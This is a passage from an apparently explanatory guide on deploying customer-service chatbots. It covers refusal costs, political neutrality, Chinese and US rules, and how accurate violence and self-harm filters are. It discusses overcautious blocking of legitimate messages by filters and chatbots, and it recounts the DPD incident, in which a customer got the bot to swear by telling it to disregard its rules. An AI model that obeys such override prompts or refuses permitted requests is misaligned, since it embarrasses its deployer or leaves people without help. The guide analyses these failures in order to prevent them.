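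Lei and colleagues treat each needless refusal as using up part of a limited support budget. They score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −L and a needless refusal as −C, so the system should answer when p is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). This is the earlier rule with b = 1 + C and c = L − C. The threshold falls as C rises.

If a long queue raises the cost of each handover from £4 to £40, the threshold for disputes falls from 99% to 90%, and the one for opening hours drops to zero, since even a wrong answer costs only £10. The bank should stop handing over questions about opening hours when it is busy, which shortens the queue and lets the bank keep a strict threshold for disputes. The penalty for a refusal can also affect which model to buy. When Lei and colleagues raised it from 2 to 16, the ranking of the 20 models changed substantially, because a low penalty favours cautious models and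 a high one favours models that attempt more answers.

A handover can harm the customer if no one is available to take it. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer at 11 p.m. on a Saturday that it is passing her to a colleague, but no staff are working. If that Saturday is the last day for reporting a payment error, she may lose her right to dispute the payment even though the chatbot never gave her a wrong deadline. The software should check staff hours and queue length before it offers a handover, and the offer should be fixed text that the model cannot produce on its own.

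When no staff are available, the bank's software can still record the customer's dispute and give her a case number and an expected reply time. She has to give notice on Saturday, but staff can work out on Monday whether she was in time. A patient with chest pain cannot wait, so a health chatbot needs to show the local emergency number immediately. A deployer that can provide neither staff nor a safe substitute for them on a subject should keep its chatbot off that subject.

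## Handling political and ideological questions

A deployer may want to keep its chatbot off politics, but many of the rules its customers ask about are political. Parties fight elections over who gets benefits, who may enter the country and how much tax people pay. A health service gets questions about abortion and vaccines. A bank may have to explain why it has frozen a payment to a country under sanctions.

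The chatbot also speaks in the deployer's name. The courts in the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases treated a chatbot's answers as the company's own, and the public will probably see its opinions the same way. If a tax office's chatbot praises the governing party's tax cut, one screenshot can make officials appear to be campaigning.

### Four kinds of question

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
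|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "When is the last day to register to vote?" | The current rule |
| Contested fact | "Do migrants pay more in tax than they cost?" | Evidence, though the result depends on what researchers count and over how many years |
| Value dispute | "Should parents have to work to get a childcare grant?" | Nothing the deployer can look up |
| Judging a party or leader | "Which party is better for families?" | Nothing the deployer can look up, and the reply could influence a vote |

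Procedural questions have a right answer, so a chatbot has no reason to avoid them just because they mention an election. *AI Voter Help Hub* (Chatfield, 2026) describes a project to add AI chats to the website of Marion County, Indiana. The chats would answer common questions about voter registration and take some work off the call centre.

A fact is contested if the evidence is mixed or depends on definitions, not merely because politicians argue about it. There is strong evidence against some politicians' claim that vaccines cause autism, so a health chatbot that presented it as an open question would be giving a false answer.

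People also mix the four kinds in one message. "Why did this useless government cut my grant, and when do I have to reapply?" contains an insult, a possibly false claim about a cut, and a question about a deadline. Software that gives the whole message a single label will probably label it political and never answer the question about the deadline, so it should split the message first.

### How wrong facts can favour one side

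General assistants still make many mistakes about voting. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of the assistants' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. The States United Democracy Center, a US non-profit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time (*States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*).

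These figures are not rates of false answers. An outdated deadline can keep someone from voting, which is more serious than a missing link that may delay her a few minutes. An election office's own chatbot should do better than a general assistant because it can use the office's current pages. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* recommends using AI tools alongside official voter information, not in place of it.

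Wrong answers about voting procedure can favour a party even if the chatbot has no political leaning. Suppose the rules on postal voting have just changed, and a chatbot gets 10% of questions about postal voting wrong, compared with 2% of questions about voting in person. Postal voting accounts for 60% of the questions from party A's supporters and 30% of those from party B's, and the rest are about voting in person. Out of 10,000 questions from each group, party A's supporters get 680 wrong answers and party B's get 440. Instructing the chatbot to be neutral would not change this, so the office running the chatbot has to correct the answers about postal voting.

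The same can happen between languages if the translated pages are older than the originals. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined language gaps as well as accuracy and sources. A deployer should also test its chatbot in every language it offers.

Questions about candidates add another source of bias. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal. A model can describe each candidate accurately and still have much more material on one of them. Answers can also differ between users. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying this think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

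### One question under three policies

The mother from the earlier example works 10 hours a week and receives a carer's benefit, which exempts her from the grant's 16-hour rule. This time she asks, "I only work 10 hours. Is it fair that I can't get the childcare grant?" A deployer could choose among three policies for such a question:

| Policy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refuse the topic | "I can't discuss political subjects." |
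| State official facts only | "You normally have to work 16 hours a week, but not if you get a carer's benefit. Do you get one? I can't comment on whether the rule is fair." |
| Present the main views | The same facts, then: "Supporters say the rule encourages parents to work and limits the cost. Critics say it excludes parents who can't find longer hours." |

Refusing is inexpensive and easy to test, and nobody can quote a refusal as support for a party. It suits a bank whose customer asks about an election. Here it is the worst of the three replies. The chatbot treats the mother's question about eligibility as forbidden because it contains the word "fair", so she leaves without learning that she is entitled to the grant.

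She can learn about the exemption from a reply limited to official facts, and the deployer can check every sentence against a source. The best evidence for this approach comes from a voter guide that Stanford researchers based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopaedia of US politics. *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes their experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Those who used the guide rated it as accurate and unbiased. They also reported less hostility between parties and a closer match between their own policy preferences and their chosen candidates than people who used their preferred source of election information. Users' ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, as the resolved chats at ByteDance showed, but the comparison with what voters would otherwise have used is fair.

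Official information is not always neutral, though. A ministry may describe its own grant as "generous new support", and a chatbot that answers from the ministry's page can repeat the praise and cite the page as its source. A page may also be selective, for example by giving the number of families who receive the grant but not the number who lost it when the rules changed. Editors should remove praise from pages before the software indexes them. For contested facts, the chatbot should give the source and date of any figure and note when other credible estimates differ.

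Presenting the main views is the only policy that addresses the mother's question. It makes most sense when political discussion is part of the service, as in a library or a voter guide. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a three-mode chatbot about ballot measures. In one mode, it asks users which values are behind their reaction and what would change their minds. The researchers are still testing whether the chatbot helps voters.

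It is hard to decide which views count as main ones. Two views may be too few for a dispute with four sides, and giving both sides equal space misleads people when the evidence is one-sided. A model can also make a stronger case for one side without stating anything false. A government office's chatbot would also be publishing arguments against the law the office administers, in words that nobody had approved. Staff could write the arguments in advance, but they would have to do so for every disputed rule.

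Most service chatbots should therefore state the facts and decline the question of fairness in one sentence, as in the second reply. They should also decline to judge parties and leaders. If a customer asks for a judgement and also asks about a rule, the chatbot should still tell her the rule.

### Measuring even-handedness

Testers can check whether a model treats two sides alike by using paired prompts, which differ only in the side they take. One prompt might ask for a short argument in favour of the 16-hour rule and the other for a short argument against it. A model that writes three confident paragraphs for the first and one apologetic paragraph for the second is not even-handed, even if every sentence is true.

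Anthropic published a set of such prompts and a method of scoring them in 2025. The set has 60 subject categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses the same scoring method, in which a model judge does three things:

1. It reads both conversations and chooses one of three verdicts on whether they are even-handed.
2. It rates each reply on a five-level scale for how far the model did what the user asked.
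3. It rates how much each reply hedges, for example by adding counterarguments or caveats.

The researchers then subtract the score of the "pro" reply from that of the "con" reply. If 1 means full help and 5 means a flat refusal, a model that scores 1 on the argument for the rule and 3 on the argument against it has a gap of 2. If the model has a gap of −2 on a second subject, the average is zero even though it favored one side each time. The "pro" side is left-wing on gun control but right-wing on tax cuts, so testers who want to detect a party leaning have to sort the pairs by party first.

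*Clash of Languages* found that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. A government that tests its chatbot only in English therefore knows little about how the chatbot treats people who write in other languages. The judge's assessments may also shift with language, since it received its instructions in English but assessed replies in other languages.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tests for bias that users may not notice. It pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite political sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and asks the model to argue for and against each. One score compares the tone of the replies and another compares how much substantive help they give. The two scores distinguish a model that politely gives one side a weak argument from one that helps both sides equally but uses a contemptuous tone toward one.

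Another method is to give the model a political questionnaire and plot its answers on a chart. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examines how stable the resulting positions are. Its researchers expected that, for the smallest models, a position near the centre would often mean the model had barely responded to the content of the questions. A service chatbot seldom has to fill in a questionnaire, so paired prompts are closer to the work it does.

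Testing with paired prompts has limitations. A model that refuses both requests looks even-handed unless testers count refusals separately. Equal treatment is the wrong goal if one side of a pair is factually false, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. The people who choose the pairs also decide which subjects are equivalent, and Obama and Reagan, for example, differ in more than their party. The judge is also a language model and may have the same political bias as the model it is judging.

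Training can also make the test less reliable. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes 3,240 new pairs that researchers wrote in Anthropic's categories to train a model to be more even-handed. A model trained on such pairs may score well on them without treating customers more evenly.

Most published pairs are requests for arguments or essays, but a deployer can write pairs that suit its service. For example, testers could put "I vote Labour" or "I vote Conservative" before the same question about the childcare grant. Both replies should include the same rule, exemption and offer of help. As with the New York chatbot, testers should send each version several times.

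### What a product inherits from its model

Most deployers build on another company's model and may inherit some of that model's political tendencies. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models scenarios about international conflicts and swapped the countries. The smaller of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rejected a scenario's premise for one country but accepted it for the other in 22.3% of pairs, and the larger did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially lowered the bias scores of both Qwen models, so much of the difference lay in whether the models engaged with the scenario.

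For an immigration office, this could mean that a chatbot answers a question about visas for citizens of one country but disputes the wording of the same question about another. The study doesn't show that this would happen, because it tested models and not finished services. It also doesn't identify the cause of the pattern, which could be Chinese content rules, the training text, or later training that had nothing to do with politics.

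There is much less direct evidence about finished products. A deployer's instructions, documents and guardrails can change how a model behaves, and further training can change it a great deal, as ByteDance's experiments with hallucination showed. A system prompt may stop a model from volunteering opinions, but the model may still tend to refuse questions about certain countries.

The deployer therefore has to test the finished chatbot. Testers who ask 50 pairs of ordinary questions, with only the country changed within each pair, would almost certainly notice one-sided replies if they occurred at the larger Qwen model's rate of 14.2%. At a rate of 2.8%, they would see no one-sided replies about one time in four. Some differences are legitimate, such as those that follow from visa rules for different nationalities. Someone who knows the rules therefore has to read the replies.

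### China's content standard

China regulates generative AI services directly through its Interim Measures of 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* discusses an early draft of a technical standard and explains that such standards supply the practical detail. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in translation as State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks a recommended standard, but providers have a strong reason to meet this one because it supports the official filing and registration of services. It applies to services offered to the public and is aimed mainly at those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

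The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, harming the national image, pornography | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | None |
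| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | None |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in medical or financial information | None |

Providers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500, so each provider decides what most of the library covers.

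The rules on refusals require a provider to build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model must refuse and one that it must not refuse. The first covers the political and discrimination risks. The second includes questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second.

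With 300 questions, the second limit allows 15 refusals. A model whose true rate of needless refusals is 5% would exceed the limit by chance in about four tests out of ten. At a true rate of 3%, it would fail about one test in 50. A provider that wants to pass reliably therefore has to stay well below the limit, and it cannot do so by blocking every message that mentions the political system.

A specialised service, such as a bank's chatbot, may leave irrelevant subjects like heroic martyrs out of its list of questions to answer, but those subjects then have to appear in its list of questions to refuse. The bank's chatbot has to decline an ordinary question about Chinese history that a general assistant has to answer. The Cyberspace Administration of China's guidelines for government models also apply to public offices.

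The standard's introduction justifies these rules by citing new risks from generative AI and the need for a safety baseline. Its limit on needless refusals benefits users, and few other rules set a number that anyone can test. Critics of Chinese censorship object to what the model has to suppress. "Harming the national image" is broad enough to cover an accurate account of official misconduct, and the standard measures accuracy partly by "mainstream perception". A chatbot can therefore meet the standard while withholding true information. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, find it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

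### Neutrality rules for US federal purchases

The United States applies its neutrality rules through government contracts. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies must apply them. OMB oversees the agencies for the White House.

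The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. The order, as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma, but OMB's wording of the principle omits the example.

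Vendors have to supply the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training, risks or test results, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For a chatbot that serves the public, an agency may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests, for which the memo gives paired prompts as an example. It can also ask about any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. The memo sets no pass mark for any of these tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency must be able to end the contract.

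The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them there too. They expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates that its buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Harper reports that the accompanying memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has softened its own version. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality, while the June draft required them to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had major objections to that draft.

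The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers chatbots, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually and objectively. They have seven days to report a significant change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

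The case for these rules is that an agency should not pass on a vendor's politics to the public as if they were official information. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should evaluate models for bias. But she worries that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means, so officials could use the term to exclude vendors whose content they dislike. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most of the neutrality language and thinks the changes reflect how unworkable it was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause less open to political abuse than the drafts, but thinks it still leaves officials some room to pressure vendors.

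The criticism about vagueness is hard to answer without a published test. If a federal benefits chatbot explains that a programme gives priority to a disadvantaged group, one official may see this as a fact about the law and another as ideological content. A vendor can reduce the risk by basing the explanation on the text of the law and not commenting on whether the priority is right.

### Selling the same chatbot under both regimes

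The Chinese standard covers services for the public, whether a company or a government office runs them. The US rules cover what federal agencies buy, so they don't restrict what a private bank's chatbot tells its customers. They can still affect the bank if a developer adjusts a model for federal buyers and sells the same version to everyone.

Chinese and US demands diverge widely when a user requests an essay in favour of Taiwan's independence. In China, a provider would have to treat the request as separatism and refuse it. If a model sold to a US agency refused this essay but wrote one for unification, it would do badly on a paired-prompt test, and the agency could ask whether the developer had changed the model to satisfy a foreign government.

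A company that sells in both countries will probably need separate configurations, with different filters, instructions and possibly models. It has to test each one after every update. A deployer elsewhere should ask which configuration it is buying, because a refusal that one country's law requires may be over-blocking in another.

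## Screening for violent and abusive content

A violent word in a message reveals little about the person who wrote it. Suppose a benefits office receives these three messages in one morning:

- "I'll stab whoever stopped my payments."
- "My husband says he'll stab me if I leave. Can I claim on my own?"
- "I was stabbed at work. Can I get compensation?"

Of the three people, only the one whose payments stopped is threatening anyone. The wife is in danger, and the injured worker has an ordinary question about a claim. A filter that blocks all three messages turns away two people the office exists to help and hides the threat from the staff who might have to deal with it.

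### What each message needs

Deciding what should happen after a filter flags a message is as important as choosing the filter. A deployer could start from these responses and have its security, clinical and legal staff adapt them:

| Message | Bank | Clinic | Government office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against someone | Alert security staff, who can warn the branch | Alert staff on site, and a clinician if the writer is a patient | Alert the office or official the writer named |
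| Abuse aimed at the chatbot or staff | Answer the question in it | Answer, and ask about pain or confusion | Answer, because rude people have the same rights |
| Graphic description of violence | Offer the fraud or domestic abuse team | Ask about injuries and show the emergency number | Explain how to claim and where to report the crime |
| Request for harmful help | Refuse to trace a partner through card payments | Refuse to explain how to sedate someone secretly, and alert a clinician | Refuse to reveal a former partner's address |
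| Self-harm | Show crisis contacts, offer trained staff and pause debt reminders | Show crisis contacts and have a clinician take over | Show crisis contacts, offer trained staff and keep the claim open |

A customer who makes a threat may still turn up at the branch after the chatbot refuses to continue the chat, so an alert has to reach someone who can act within minutes. That person needs the whole conversation to judge whether the threat is serious, because "I'll kill him" may be an angry remark about a football manager.

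A victim's partner may read her email, so the chatbot should not send a transcript to the address on a joint account, and it should ask how staff can contact her safely.

Some messages fit several categories. "How many of these tablets is too many?" could come from a careful patient, a parent whose toddler has opened the packet, or someone considering suicide. A clinic's chatbot can ask whether anyone has already taken any and show the emergency number in the same reply.

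If a customer writes to a bank's chatbot, "I can't pay this and I don't want to be here any more," the chatbot should give crisis contacts rather than end the chat for inappropriate language. The contacts should be fixed text, chosen for the customer's country. The chatbot should also return to the debt, since it may be part of the reason for the message.

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examines what happens when a child tells a chatbot about abuse at home. Every classifier in its audit produced a flag meant to block, filter or refuse, which would suppress the child's message. Alerting a parent could make matters worse if the parent is the abuser. Abuse is also hard to detect, because children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", and a sensitive filter would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. If children might use a service, its deployer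 has to decide who will receive such alerts before switching on the filter.

### Abuse from the chatbot

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel delivery firm DPD, got its chatbot to swear and to insult the company. Gregory (2024), in *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, reports that when Beauchamp told the chatbot to exaggerate its hatred of DPD, it called the company "the worst delivery firm in the world". It also swore when he told it to swear and disregard any rules. His screenshots got more than a million views. DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and switched off the AI part of the chat.

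Beauchamp had asked for the insults, so they did him no harm. His original complaint was that the chatbot could not answer his queries. The insults embarrassed DPD, which could easily have avoided some of that embarrassment. A delivery firm's chatbot never needs to swear, so a simple list of banned words would have blocked the reply that contained swearing. The list would not have stopped the chatbot from calling DPD slow and unreliable, because those are ordinary words. To prevent that, a firm needs to limit which subjects the chatbot may discuss and test that limit after every update.

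Filters on a chatbot's replies can generally be stricter than filters on customers' messages. Customers may have to use violent words to explain what happened to them, while a bank's chatbot seldom needs any. If a filter wrongly blocks a draft reply, the system can write another or hand the conversation to staff, so the mistake need only cause a delay.

### Keyword lists

The simplest filter checks each message against a list of forbidden words or phrases. It is fast and costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. But it cannot identify who is threatening whom. All three messages to the benefits office would match "stab", while "You'll be sorry when I find out where you live" would match nothing on most lists.

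A chatbot at Virgin Money, a British bank, apparently treated the bank's own name as an insult. In January 2025, David Birch, a commentator on financial technology, asked it whether he could merge two Virgin Money ISAs (tax-free savings accounts). It answered, "Please don't use words like that," and warned that it would end the chat. According to Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*, the bank said there was "more at work than just single word exception", so the cause may not have been a plain word list. The bank removed the chatbot, which was one of its older ones. Its newer chatbot, Redi, did not make the same mistake when asked the same question. Birch got his answer from the bank's staff on LinkedIn, but most customers would not get an answer that way.

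Word lists also miss a lot. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four older filters, including a word list published by the picture agency Shutterstock, with three newer guardrail models. The older filters flagged none of 2,948 sentences that the guardrail models had put in categories such as toxicity. The guardrail models did not agree well with each other, so some of those sentences may have been harmless.

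A short list can still be useful for screening outgoing text or bringing a message to someone's attention, but a match is a poor reason to block a customer.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from thousands of messages people marked as safe or unsafe. It assigns each message a category, such as violence, with a score or severity level. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the written rules. It infers them from the marked examples, so changing the rules means retraining it.

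Microsoft offers deployers a classifier that rates hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Its definitions take context into account. For example, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is safe, a personal experience of violence is low if the writer has no violent intent, and a threat is at least medium. If the classifier followed these definitions perfectly, it would rate a worker's brief report of being stabbed lower than a threat to stab an official. But graphic descriptions of violence also count as medium, so a detailed report could get the same level as the threat.

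The self-harm category has a more serious problem, because a bank that keeps Microsoft's default filter setting could block a customer's message saying that he wants to die. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that the default blocks users' prompts rated medium severity or above in all four categories. Medium includes wishes and personal experiences related to self-harm or suicide. Microsoft's example of low severity is someone who asks for advice about thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death. The bank should use a self-harm flag to trigger the crisis contacts and a handover instead.

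Setting names can also be misleading. "Low" flags everything of low severity or higher, so it catches the most messages, yet Microsoft labels it the "least restrictive" setting. Staff should send a few test messages to find out what a setting does.

Screening software can give a harmless question a high score because of its subject. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used commercial software to score the 22,066 questions in their CitizenQuery-UK benchmark for toxicity and bias, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity scores were very low overall and exceeded 0.2 only for questions that mentioned violence or crime. Bias scores were generally high and varied a lot. The ten questions with the highest bias scores were all harmless requests for advice. Three were about discrimination at work, and the others concerned age or mentioned countries such as Ireland,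 Ukraine and Morocco, including one about someone who had come from Jamaica in 1972.

Majithia and colleagues judged the scores irrelevant to their work. An immigration office that used the scores to block messages would turn people away for naming their home country. A toxicity limit of 0.5 might block no messages in this set, but a crime victim's message would still score closer to the limit than a message about renewing a passport.

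### Models that read a written policy

The newest kind of filter is a language model that takes a message and the deployer's own rules as input. A bank might write, "Flag a message if the writer threatens someone. Do not flag it if the writer reports a threat that someone else made." OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, returns a verdict and the reasoning behind it. The filter described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) can also list the categories that a message violates. If the filter keeps flagging messages from victims, staff can rewrite the rule the same day without retraining the model.

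Accuracy is still limited. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% of cases right on an internal test that supplied several policies at once and required a correct verdict on every one. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than this, because small errors add up. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each, independently, would get all ten right in only 48% of cases. Even so, a deployer who puts violence, self-harm, fraud and politics into one request should expect more mistakes than the score for any single policy suggests.

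OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform a reasoning model, and that reasoning about every message takes more time and computing power. It therefore uses a small, fast classifier to pick out messages on sensitive subjects and has the reasoning model review only those. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that differ from the ones supplied, so an auditor can't treat it as a reliable record of why the system blocked someone.

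The amount of detail in a policy strongly affects how many posts a model flags. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different amounts of the rulebook of Bluesky, a social network. When given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. Some filters cannot use such detailed rules. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model from Meta, did much worse than the general model it was built from, even when given the full policy.

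### How accurate current filters are

Researchers usually summarise a filter's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages the filter catches (recall) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision). A perfect filter scores 100. F1 depends on the mix of messages in the test, so a separate test on harmless messages that sound harmful shows over-blocking more clearly.

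Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran several filters on the same items. The last two columns of the table show how many harmless prompts each one flagged in two such tests:

| Filter | F1, English prompts | F1, prompts in five other languages | Flagged in PHTest | Flagged in OR-Bench hard-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8 | 56.3 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
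| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 89.9 | 88.3 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86.3 | 83.4 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | 88.9 | 87.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% |

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has the best F1 scores but flagged about four in five of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench hard-1k. Llama Guard 4 flagged far fewer harmless prompts but missed more of the harmful ones. Polyglot-DC2-Guard seems to avoid this trade-off, but it is the researchers' own product. OR-Bench hard-1k contains the thousand hardest prompts of a larger set, so a bank's false-alarm rate on ordinary messages should be lower than 82% or 90%. A victim support service might come closer to those rates because its users often describe violence.

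The benchmarks used to test filters contain mistakes. The company Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its filter disagreed with English benchmarks and found the benchmark wrong in 51.5% of them (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). One benchmark, for example, labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Astroware used its own rules to decide which labels were wrong, but a difference of one or two F1 points between products still means little.

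Filters also do worse when people phrase a harmful request to look legitimate. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 filters on violations of rules drawn from AI regulations and policy documents. Many of the rules concern matters other than violence. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B caught 40% of plainly worded violations but only 4% of those that read like professional enquiries. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% and 72% respectively, but it also flagged 27% of the harmless questions matched to the plainly worded violations. Unlike most of the others, it was given the relevant rule. Deliberate attempts to defeat the filters lowered most of the scores further. GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all the attempts that GDS recorded, but a deployer should still assume that some harmful messages will get through and limit what the chatbot can do with them.

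### Outside English

Over-blocking is often much worse in languages other than English. In Astroware's tests, the smaller of its two filters flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages such as Thai and Vietnamese. The rate for European languages and Hebrew was 16.2%. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the English rate as 4.3% in its text but 22.1% in a table, so the size of the gap between English and the other languages is unclear. The larger filter still flagged more than half of the harmless prompts in both Asian groups.

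In an early design of its filter, Astroware translated only the harmful training examples, so the filter learned to associate other scripts with harmful content. It rated a Chinese sentence meaning "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Filters can also miss threats. *X-Guard* (2025) reports 97% accuracy for its filter on 500 English examples and 70% on about 65,000 in other languages, where it missed 35% of the unsafe ones. The gap is large, though the two sets differ in more than language. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifier on only eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. A city office that serves people in Tamil or Vietnamese should therefore not let a filter block messages in those languages until people who speak them have checked what it flags.

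### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, and 100 of them are real threats. Its filter catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All messages | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are right, or about 4.5%, even though the filter is reasonably good. Harmless messages outnumber threats by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. On a benchmark with 1,000 threats and 1,000 harmless messages, the same filter would flag 950 threats and 20 harmless messages, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that 98% of its flags on the benchmark were right.

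Flags on real posts are also wrong more often when harmful content is rare. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, 2.7% of which people judged harmful. Four models with the full policy caught 58% to 67% of the harmful posts, and between 31% and 55% of their flags were correct. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which were harmful, 87% or 88% of the same models' flags were correct. A bank probably gets a smaller share of harmful messages than a social network, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

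If the bank in the example automatically blocked every flagged message, it would cut off 21 harmless customers for each person making a threat. Many of those customers would probably have had to mention violence, such as the one whom a fraudster had threatened into making a payment.

The bank could have staff read the flagged messages instead. At two minutes each, the 2,093 messages would take about 70 hours. A slower, more accurate filter could screen them first. If it kept 90% of the real threats and 5% of the false alarms, staff would have about 186 messages to read, nearly half of them threats, and reading them would take about six hours. But the two filters together would miss 14 or 15 threats, compared with five for the first filter alone.

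For half of the original flags to be correct, the first filter's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. Such rates are possible for narrower tasks. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that Anthropic's two-stage system against misuse of Claude refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. That system screens for a different kind of danger, so its rate doesn't show that a bank could detect threats equally well.

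How sure the system needs to be depends on what it does next. Adding a crisis line number to a reply does little harm if the customer only meant that the app was "killing" her, so the software can do it automatically even at a low risk score. Closing an account or calling the police because of a false alarm can do great harm, so a person should read the conversation before making that decision.

### Checking an answer while the customer reads it

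Many chatbots stream their answers, showing each part as the model writes it, so a filter can judge only the text that exists so far. "You could just stop taking the tablets" looks like dangerous advice until the sentence continues "but that can cause a seizure, so call your doctor first". Other answers begin harmlessly and become harmful later.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two options for deployers. In synchronous mode, the software holds back each piece of the answer until the filter has checked it, which causes some delay. In asynchronous mode, the customer gets each piece immediately while the filter works in the background. If the filter finds something inappropriate, it blocks the rest, but the customer may already have read the first part.

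Checking an answer in smaller pieces lets the customer see text sooner but gives the filter less context. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checks 200 tokens at a time by default. That is roughly 150 English words, more than many customer service answers contain, so the customer would often still wait for the whole answer.

Some checks, such as whether a reply about a benefit includes the exception, need the complete answer and can't be done on pieces of it, whatever their size. Deployers can stream answers about opening hours and hold back those about medicines, self-harm or payment disputes until every check has finished.

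### Polite false answers

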